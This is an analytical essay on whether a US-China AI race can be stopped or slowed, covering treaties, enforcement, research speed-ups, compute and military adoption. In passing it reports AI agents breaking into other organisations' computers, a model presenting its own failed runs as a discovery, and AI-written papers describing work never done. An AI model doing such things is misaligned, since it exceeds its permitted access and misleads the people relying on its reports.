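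Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Afterwards the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he described a narrower rule, that no "major military operation" should begin unless a human was involved. An army could accept that rule and still let drones choose their own targets once a general had approved the operation.

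VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the agreement did not appear in any written statement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither side had explained how it would work. Rediff (2026) reported an even vaguer statement from Xi, who told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control". Bessent said that US-Chinese competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

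Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for a meeting in Shenzhen. Their joint declaration, in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and did not mention AI. China has long refused to negotiate limits on its nuclear weapons because it has far fewer than the United States and Russia. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* puts the Chinese arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the American and Russian ones at more than 5,000 each. Beijing could make the same argument against limits on AI chips.

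Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, but they have long disagreed about whether any rules should be binding. The United States and Russia have both resisted a binding treaty. Even a strong treaty on these weapons would not restrict the development of more powerful AI.

Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Florida on December 14 and 15. Trump says Xi will attend, according to aif.ru's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). It would be their fourth meeting since May, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*. Frequent meetings make small agreements easier, but as of December 5 neither government had proposed limits on AI training. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very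 unlikely for the foreseeable future". If AI transforms military power within the next few years, a ban will probably come too late.

### What might persuade China to sign

Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China would never accept an agreement that kept it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten to hold back China's AI ("throttling") so that China agrees to a deal under which both countries slow down. Mutual restraint looks better to China if it expects to fall further behind in a race.

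The United States could press China to agree by selling it fewer chips and cutting off the foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, and it has already begun to do both. This pressure will work only if China expects relief when it agrees, and China may doubt that an American government would restore its access to the best chips. The pressure will also weaken as China makes more of its own chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips that they could legally buy.

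China can make threats too. It responded to the 2025 tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, which many industries need, and Trump backed down, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. Another American attempt at economic pressure could end the same way. GZERO Media also expects Congress to add export controls to the annual defence bill, partly because of the scandal over the former Nvidia chief executive's affair with a suspected Chinese spy. If the controls become law, a president will find it harder to offer to lift them as part of a bargain.

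Some specialists doubt that the right offer exists. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that the United States wants stability because it benefits from the present order, while China and Russia want to overturn it. But the same reasoning would have ruled out the INF Treaty, which the Soviet Union signed even though it also wanted to change the world. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more modestly that clever ways to verify an agreement are of little use until both sides are willing to make one.

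Chinese officials may also associate the nuclear treaties of the Cold War with the Soviet Union's collapse, though Americans usually cite them as proof that enemies can cooperate. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall describes meeting Communist Party advisers and AI laboratory directors in Beijing. He mentioned to one of them that the superpowers had taken more than a decade to build up nuclear cooperation, and the official replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

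China would also have to consider whether an American promise would outlast the president who made it. A formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, while a president can drop a less formal agreement at will. The United States and Russia both have a poor record of keeping arms control agreements. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the INF Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty and the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty as abandoned. Russia stopped taking part in inspections under New START in 2023, and that treaty, the last one limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

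### Enforcement and breakout

No court or police force could make the United States or China obey an AI ban, and both can veto action by the UN Security Council. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Such a strike might work against a small country, but striking a nuclear power would carry the same risk of war as the threats of sabotage that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on.

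Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence would need little enforcement, since neither side would want to restart such a dangerous race. Each would hold back as long as it was reasonably confident that the other would too. That works if both governments keep believing in the danger. A new leader who did not believe in it could leave the agreement, and the other side's only reliable response would be to start racing as well.

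That response deters cheating only if it comes quickly. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips for six months, or 600,000 chip-months of work. One state secretly trains it on 10,000 chips, and inspectors discover the site after a year, when a fifth of the work is done. The state immediately moves the project to 100,000 of its declared chips and finishes 4.8 months later. Its rival takes four months to confirm the evidence and restart its own programme, then needs the full six months to train the model. The cheating state finishes 5.2 months earlier, but the rival's delay accounts for four of those months and the secret work for only 1.2.

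Four months may be optimistic. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, five years after it publicly accused Russia of violating it. Governments delay because they argue over evidence, hope diplomacy will work and worry about their allies. An AI agreement would have to settle in advance what counts as a violation and what each side may do about it. MIRI's draft requires a state to give a year's notice before it leaves, but a state that planned to cheat would have no reason to give notice.

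If both governments kept their idle chips in storage, either could resume training quickly, whether to break the ban or to respond to a violation. If they destroyed their training chips, or replaced them with chips that can only run approved models, neither could restart quickly and both would have more time to react. Which option is safer depends on how well inspectors can find hidden chips, because a government would be unwise to destroy its own if its rival might have kept 50,000.

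### States that stay out

At first, the United States and China could probably stop a race without the rest of the world. Few companies can make advanced chips, and most of them are in China, the United States or countries that depend on American protection. If Washington and Beijing both refused to supply a country that stayed out, it would struggle to build a large AI project. After India tested a bomb in 1974 using material from a civilian programme, the main exporters of nuclear technology similarly formed a group to restrict their sales.

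Countries that stayed out of the ban could help one of the parties cheat. The US chip rule of November 2026 covers foreign data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing. It also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because US officials think buyers there might send the chips on to China. Under a ban, a secret project could get computing through the same routes. Inspectors would need access to data centres in those countries, whose governments might ask for something in return.

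The problem of countries outside the ban would grow as training became more efficient, because more of them could reach dangerous capabilities with chips they already had. The INF Treaty had a similar problem. It bound only the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, so China was free to build large numbers of the missiles the treaty banned. American officials cited both this and Russia's cheating as reasons for leaving. An AI ban that began with two countries would eventually have to include many more.

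### Would a disaster change their minds?

Many people who think a ban is impossible today expect a disaster to make it possible. Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI describes such a scenario, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that deadly mistakes in military AI will recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

The Cuban missile crisis is the best evidence on whether rival powers would sign such a ban. Within a year of coming close to nuclear war, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. But those measures barely limited their arsenals. The first agreement to cap long-range missiles came in 1972, ten years after the crisis. By then, each side had more than enough to destroy the other.

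The events of 2026 look similar so far. After OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers, company leaders called for a slowdown and the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel, but neither government agreed to slow down. A much worse accident might lead to more, especially if it clearly harmed both countries and nobody could mistake it for an attack. But if one country's AI agents shut down the other's power grid, the victim might not believe it was an accident.

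A disaster can also show governments how powerful a technology is. After the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, it proposed in 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, with inspections, and to give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and did not want foreign inspectors on its territory. Stalin had already ordered his scientists to work faster, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

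## Is AI progress likely to be slow?

Even without a war or a treaty, AI might advance too slowly to give any state a decisive military advantage. The delay could come in AI research, in the adoption of AI by armed forces, or in the production of weapons and robots. A long delay in any of these would hold back a state that hopes to overpower its rivals with better weapons. But cyber operations need very little production, and an intelligence agency can adopt a new model faster than an army can, so only slow research would hold back every part of the race.

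### A forecast from 2023

One of the most detailed cases for slow progress is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Allyn-Feuer, a director of AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI. They listed ten things that would have to happen for AI to be able to do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour by 2043, and estimated the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened.

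| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 per hour of human-level work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not prevent it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, for instance by advising caution | 90% |
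| War does not prevent it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not prevent it | 90% |
| A severe depression does not prevent it | 95% |

Multiplied together, these chances come to 0.4%.

The forecast gives war a 30% chance of derailing AI, and regulation the same. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, but also an attack by a country such as Russia because an American AGI threatened its economy and armed forces. Part of the 30% for war therefore covers wars that the race would cause, which would come too late to prevent it. If war and regulation were certain not to interfere, the estimate would still rise only to 0.8%, because most of the pessimism comes from the technical steps.

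Critics of such forecasts object that multiplying a long chain of probabilities always gives a low answer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that this was almost inevitable with ten steps, but said the low answer would be unfair if a forecast overlooked other routes to the same result or failed to adjust each estimate for the success of the earlier steps. They thought they had avoided both mistakes. For example, they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than the world does today.

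The second mistake is hard to avoid completely. If AI could already learn any job faster than a person, it could help design cheaper chips and better robots, and several of the later steps would become much more likely at once. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI would speed up hardware much. Small errors also compound over ten steps. Adding ten percentage points to every estimate, capped at 100%, raises the result almost sixfold, to 2.3%.

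Later evidence has weakened the step on running costs most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the computing power of a human brain at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, though they allowed that AI might need ten thousand times less or more. An H100 chip performs about 10^15, so matching even the lower figure would take 100,000 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, an hour of human-level work would cost $200,000. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day. Today's agents fall short of doing nearly all valuable work, but the work they can do costs far less than the brain comparison suggested.

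Chip production has also grown quickly. In the forecast, 100,000 silicon wafers would be easy to supply and a billion would be nearly impossible. According to *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, the world was on course in August 2026 to have about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, a tenfold increase in under two and a half years. At roughly 60 large chips per wafer, 200 million chips would take more than three million wafers. The premise that robots are much worse than human bodies has held up better.

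Even if the 0.4% estimate were right, it would be a poor guide to the chance of a military race. A government would pay far more than $25 an hour for AI that could design a better missile, and that AI would not need a robot body. Removing the steps on cost and robots raises the estimate to about 4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders deliberately excluded superhuman AI that was too expensive for ordinary work, but such AI could still change the military balance.

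### How fast research is moving

In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. The same month, an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design an operating system from scratch. The model directed more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

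Mathematics and software suit AI because a computer can quickly check the result, so a model can fail many times and try again. A missile design can't be checked as quickly. But AI research is more like software than missile design, because it consists largely of writing code and running experiments on computers.

OpenAI reached its goal of an "automated research intern" in September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of tasks the company's agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for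 tasks of four to eight hours.

The success rates vary widely by task. In October's figures, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Agents still struggle with research judgment and experiment planning, and often hand in work that looks complete but needs a lot of correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

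METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI had caused most of the current speed-up and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that it saw no serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

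Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR's access to internal data makes its view more persuasive than an outsider's, but it estimated the speed-up at anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

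### Why twelvefold productivity might only double progress

In an informal poll, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Yet progress only doubled. The employees may have exaggerated, but both figures could be right if AI speeds up only part of the work.

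Suppose AI makes a share *f* of the work go *k* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. Research as a whole then goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *k*)

If AI does its share of the research 12 times as fast (*k* = 12), research as a whole goes twice as fast when that share, *f*, is about 55%. If AI never helped with the other 45%, research could never go more than 2.2 times as fast, even if AI did its share instantly. If AI took over enough of the rest to raise *f* to 90%, with *k* still at 12, research would go nearly six times as fast.

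The pace of AI progress therefore depends heavily on the work that AI has not yet sped up. Researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running, and those at OpenAI still rarely hand high-level planning to agents. They also have to wait for experiments to finish, and experiments need chips. OpenAI expects hard-to-automate tasks and compute to limit progress more as the easier work speeds up.

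### When AI might take over AI research

The AI Futures Project, whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* imagined an intelligence explosion in 2027, revises its forecasts every few months. The forecasts use two milestones. An "automated coder" is AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI so good that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

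In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward its forecasts for the automated coder by more than a year, because AI agents had improved at programming faster than expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved them slightly earlier again. After METR's report on Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the forecast for the superhuman researcher to 2027. It calculated that AI was already speeding up progress by about as much as the forecasters' original scenario had predicted for five months later. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz considers 2027 possible but slightly less likely than not.

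| Date in 2026 | Who | Milestone | Forecast or goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (median), previously late 2029 |
| August | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| September | OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Company goal of March 2028 |
| November | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown |
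| November | Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

The August forecast introduced a method that extrapolates from how much faster AI makes programmers. To use invented numbers, suppose AI makes programmers three times as fast, a gain of 2 over working without it, and a company could do without them once the speed-up reached 30, a gain of 29. The gain would have to grow 14.5-fold, which is nearly four doublings. That would take about 15 months if the gain doubled every four months, or 31 months if it doubled every eight. Nobody has measured the doubling time precisely or knows what speed-up would make programmers unnecessary.

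The first milestone is an automated coder, which would be worth all of a company's programmers. OpenAI's survey of its researchers gives a rough idea of how far away that is. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of the people on their team to keep their coding agents for three months.

The forecasts come from a small group of people who read the same evidence and one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A forecast that moves by a year within months should also have a wide margin of error. But all the main revisions in 2026 moved the dates earlier, and forecasters who expect slow research now have to explain why a trend that has been speeding up would stop.

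### What AI still does badly

Forecasters often measure AI by the length of the tasks it can finish, counted in the time a person would need. On benchmarks, the best models succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam estimates from internal company data that models reach the same success rate only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from benchmarks were 33 to 41 times as long.

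A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the length of real tasks doubled every four months, the rate Kokotajlo assumed for benchmark tasks in April, the gap would delay the forecasts by only 20 months. Naam thinks real tasks are lengthening much more slowly, so the gap keeps growing, in which case the delay could be many years. The record from inside the companies covers less than a year, which is too short to show whether he is right.

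OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours is consistent with Naam's figure of 16 minutes. An agent can often finish a long task and still fail too often to work unsupervised. At that rate, it would complete a project of three such tasks in a row only about 10% of the time (0.46^3).

Epoch AI tested models on its own work, such as designing charts and planning research. In October it gave six models 11 tasks and marked the results by the standard it expects of its staff (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models met 65% of the requirements. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this still counts as failure because a manager would have rejected or returned every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not give an answer, then reported the missing answers as an important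 discovery about the models it was testing. But Epoch had to drop one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt.

In November Epoch tested six newer models, including the two that led its index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the staff standard on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, which are serious weaknesses in a researcher.

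Carnegie Mellon University ran a harder test, with 15 open scientific problems from experts at US national laboratories. Nine AI systems wrote 135 papers, and none met all the requirements, according to Inc. Russia. About 114 failed on scientific honesty, mostly because they described work the systems had not done. An AI graded the papers, and human scientists agreed with its judgments of quality only about two-thirds of the time, so the exact count is uncertain. Still, weapons laboratories would have to check such work closely, which would use up some of the time that AI saved.

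AI's performance on paid work is low but rising fast. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of freelance projects, from architecture to animation, that AI can complete as well as a professional. The best system completed 2.5% when the index began, and Claude Fable 5 later completed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

These tests are good evidence that AI could not run a laboratory alone in late 2026, but weaker evidence that research will be slow, because people can check AI's results and keep the good ones. Most of the speed-up at Anthropic came about this way.

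### Chips, money and local opposition

AI companies also need more chips every year, and growth in the chip supply has slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter now grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the compute available to researchers grows at the same rate, and better algorithms triple its value each year, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year instead of 18-fold. The slowdown would therefore delay a thousandfold increase by one year, from 2.4 years to 3.4.

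The capacity to run agents has grown faster than raw computing power, because newer chips have more memory and exchange data more quickly. That capacity rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak computing speed rose 2.6-fold, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch expects growth to slow. Moving from Nvidia's H200 to its GB300 multiplied each chip's capacity by eight, but the next generation should multiply it by only 2.2.

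AI companies could run short of money before they run short of chips. Five technology companies spent $230 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Four of them now spend more on these projects than their businesses bring in, so they depend on lenders and shareholders. OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion in its latest funding round but raised $11 billion. Chip stocks lost about a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

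A crash would slow the construction of data centres, but the chips already installed would keep working. The AI industry's revenue also reached an annual rate of $345 billion in October, 4.2 times the rate a year earlier. If investors withdrew anyway, a government that feared losing a race could pay for data centres itself, as it pays for warships. A crash would therefore be most likely to cause a long delay if governments did not yet see AI as decisive.

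Local opposition to data centres is a newer obstacle. On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres and sided against the data centres in nearly every one, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). People worry about electricity bills, water and pollution. More than 70% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so refusals there matter. But developers can look for friendlier towns or countries, and Chinese officials don't need to win local referendums. If opposition slowed American companies while China kept building, it would shrink the American lead without stopping the race.

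### How quickly can armies adopt AI?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument for slow adoption. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they rearranged their buildings and work around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread as fast as people and organisations can change, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

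That description seems to fit armies well, but Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and the pressures are different. Waiting five years for a safer product makes a hospital somewhat less efficient, but it may cause an army to lose a war.

Armed forces acquire new weapons very slowly in peacetime. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2025 that large weapon programmes take almost 12 years on average to deliver even a first usable version. Testing takes up some of that time, and AI makes testing harder. To be 95% sure that an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 uses, an army needs about 3,000 trials in a row without a mistake (0.999^3,000 ≈ 5%). If it then updates the software, it may have to start again. Simulation can provide most of the trials, but only if somebody has shown that it resembles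 a real battlefield.

Software for planning and intelligence spreads faster. In 2017, the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. In the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used its successor, the Maven Smart System, in strikes on 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. The figure comes from a Pentagon official cited in an investment article, *The State of the AI Market in Wartime* (Heffernan, 2026). It shows that AI was in routine use in a major war, but not how much of the work the software did or how often it was wrong. Reaching that point took nine years, though a better model can now go into a system that officers already know.

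Armed forces adopt new technology faster during a war. Ukraine expects to make about five times as many drones in 2026 as it did in 2024. Its units can try a new design at the front, report what went wrong and receive a changed version within weeks. They accept failures that a peacetime army would not, because delay also gets people killed. Slow adoption is therefore partly a choice, and a government that thought it was losing a race could choose to move faster. Armed forces are most likely to change quickly in a crisis, when a faulty system would do the most harm.

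Faster AI research also increases the reward for faster adoption. If two armies are both five years behind the frontier and one cuts its delay to three, its AI will be two years more advanced than its rival's. If research then doubles in speed, those two years will contain four years of progress at the old pace. Armies' slowness to adopt AI may hold back a race at first, but it also leaves a large advantage for whichever state overcomes it.

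### Factories and robots

The case for slow progress is strongest in physical production. *World Robotics 2025*, from the International Federation of Robotics, counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, 54% of them in China. The yearly total had hardly changed since 2021. If the world needed another 95 million robots before they could do much of its factory work, making them would take 175 years at the 2024 rate, or between seven and eight years if production doubled every year.

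The software that controls robots is improving much faster than that. On a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for the previous version, though a simulation leaves out much of what goes wrong in a real factory. Better software makes it worth buying more robots, but someone still has to manufacture the motors, gears and batteries.

Governments can expand production quickly when they are frightened enough. The United States made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, largely by converting car plants and hiring millions of new workers. Output doubled each year on average. AI could help by designing parts that are easier to make and by training workers, and robots could replace some of those workers. AI could do less to speed up opening a mine, pouring concrete or building a power station. Complex weapons would remain much slower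 to build than drones, since a single missile submarine takes about a decade.

If AI took over most AI research in 2028 and a government then expanded production as fast as the United States did after 1940, it could have vast numbers of new drones and missiles by about 2032. With peacetime procurement, the same build-up could last into the 2040s.

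## Would slow progress make the race less dangerous?

Slow progress would probably not stop the United States and China from competing, but it would make any lead less valuable. A state is in danger if its rival's forces improve greatly in the time it needs to catch up. If military capability doubles every *T* years and one state is *L* years ahead, that state is stronger by a factor of

2^(*L* ÷ *T*)

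If capability doubles every ten years, a state with a one-year lead is 7% stronger than its rival. With the same lead, it is 4 times as strong if capability doubles every six months, and 16 times as strong if it doubles every three months. A government that can tolerate a rival 7% stronger than itself might take desperate risks to stop that rival from becoming 16 times as strong.

This rough formula leaves out how many weapons each side has, where they would fight, what countermeasures the weaker side could use and how easily it could copy the leader.

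### Why a few months might matter

In a 2011 paper on arms races and intelligence explosions, Shulman and Armstrong argued that automated weapons would not in themselves upset the balance between the leading armies. A state that was slightly behind could still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. They worried more about a state that used AI to speed up all its research. A rival only a few months behind could then lag by many generations of technology, and a gap that large was much more likely to let the leader safely disarm a nuclear power.

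In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the lead a project typically has over its rivals with the time AI might take to go from human level to superintelligence, which he called the takeoff. *Superintelligence 6*, from an online reading group on the book, summarises his three cases. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. For examples of such leads, Bostrom looked at six Cold War technologies. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States, but only one month separated the first Soviet and American astronauts. The longest gap was about five years. With leads like these, the first project would finish a fast takeoff before anyone else began, while several projects would probably go through a slow one together.

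A moderate takeoff may or may not make the race less dangerous, partly because progress may speed up towards the end. A slow start does little to reduce the danger if the last stage is fast. In Bostrom's example, AI takes nine months to reach the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, then only three more to become superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead would finish three months before its rival reached that point.

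Some critics doubt that any single project could pull so far ahead. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks intelligence consists of many separate skills, so there is no one place to improve it. In a comment on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that very fast change could give one project a decisive advantage, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. These objections are more convincing for companies than for countries. Christiano later agreed that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter periods as progress sped up.

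### Why a lead may shrink

The formula treats the size of the lead and the speed of progress as independent, but faster progress can also help the follower catch up. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) at first overlooked this. He argued that since the Industrial Revolution, a state 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years might be enough.

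A few months later he found a mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused the number of extra ideas the leader has with the time the follower needs to find them. If everyone finds ideas ten times faster, a leader needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

For example, suppose capability doubles every two years, so a one-year lead makes a state 41% stronger than its follower. Suppose AI then makes progress four times faster, so capability doubles every six months. If each state relies entirely on its own secret discoveries, the follower still needs a year to catch up, and the leader becomes four times as strong as the follower. If both states rely almost entirely on discoveries that either can use, the follower needs only three months, and the leader is still 41% stronger.

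The danger of fast progress therefore depends on who benefits from it. Published research and copied models help both sides, while an AI system that improves itself in a secret laboratory helps only its owner. *Superintelligence* similarly argues that followers who fall too far behind may no longer understand the leader's technology well enough to copy it.

### How far behind is China?

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated in December 2026 that Chinese AI models were about six to seven months behind American ones. The estimate is based on release dates. American companies often hold back their best models for months, so the real gap might be two months longer.

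Other estimates are similar, though they measure different things. In spring 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The center thought the gap was growing, while an independent index showed it fairly steady. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months as export controls tighten and American companies make their models harder to copy.

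Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, called the gap "effectively closed". Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* explains that the best American model led by only 2.7% in March. This lead in scores doesn't contradict an estimate of seven months, because a follower might still need several months to gain the last few points.

China would be much further behind if it could not learn from American work. ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would then be 13 to 14 months. It starts from an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. That alone should put them about 13 months ahead. But Chinese companies make up about half of that lead through distillation, training a model on another model's answers. They can also read American research,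 and buy training data months later at a much lower price.

The same advantage in compute gives a shorter lead when progress is faster. If 16 times as much compute gives a 13-month lead at today's pace, it would give a lead of only six and a half months if progress were twice as fast.

American companies are trying to prevent distillation, partly by hiding their models' reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. Anyone who uses a model to write software can still see the code it produces and the steps it takes. ChinaTalk thinks coding is where Chinese companies have learned most from American models. Coding is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

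The table applies the formula to leads of 7 and 14 months, which are close to ChinaTalk's two estimates. The last column shows how long a lead a state would need in order to be four to eight times as strong as its rival.

| Capability doubles every | Value of a 7-month lead | Value of a 14-month lead | Lead needed to be 4 to 8 times as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4% | 8% | 20 to 30 years |
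| 2 years | 22% | 50% | 4 to 6 years |
| 6 months | 2.2 times | 5 times | 12 to 18 months |
| 3 months | 5 times | 25 times | 6 to 9 months |

Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness cites the 1991 Gulf War as a case where a technological lead of 20 to 30 years proved decisive. If military capability doubled about every ten years at the time, which is only a guess, that lead multiplied the American-led coalition's strength by four to eight. China's present lag would give the United States a similar advantage only if capability doubled about every three months. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons and faced a much larger air force, so even a factor of eight might not be enough against China.

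No one seems to know how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington this question. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies implied that a larger lead was always better. But if capability doubled every six months, widening the lead from 7 months to 14 would more than double the American advantage. China would then have more reason to fear the United States, even if American leaders wanted the extra time only for safety.

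### From better models to stronger forces

A country can lag in AI models without lagging in military power. Suppose American models are seven months ahead, but the US military takes five years to put a model into use and the PLA takes four. Chinese forces would then be using AI five months ahead of what American forces were using. Differences in how quickly militaries adopt AI, which Scharre stresses, could therefore easily outweigh a seven-month lead in models.

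Numbers could also cancel a lead in quality. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out that when every weapon can fire at any enemy, an army's strength is proportional to the quality of its weapons and to the square of their number. An army with twice as many drones could therefore match an enemy whose drones were four times as good. This favours China, which has far more drone factories. *Against racing to AGI* also doubts that a state that won the race to AGI could completely dominate the losers. Lanchester's rule is much less useful for cyber operations, where a state can copy its best program at almost no cost.

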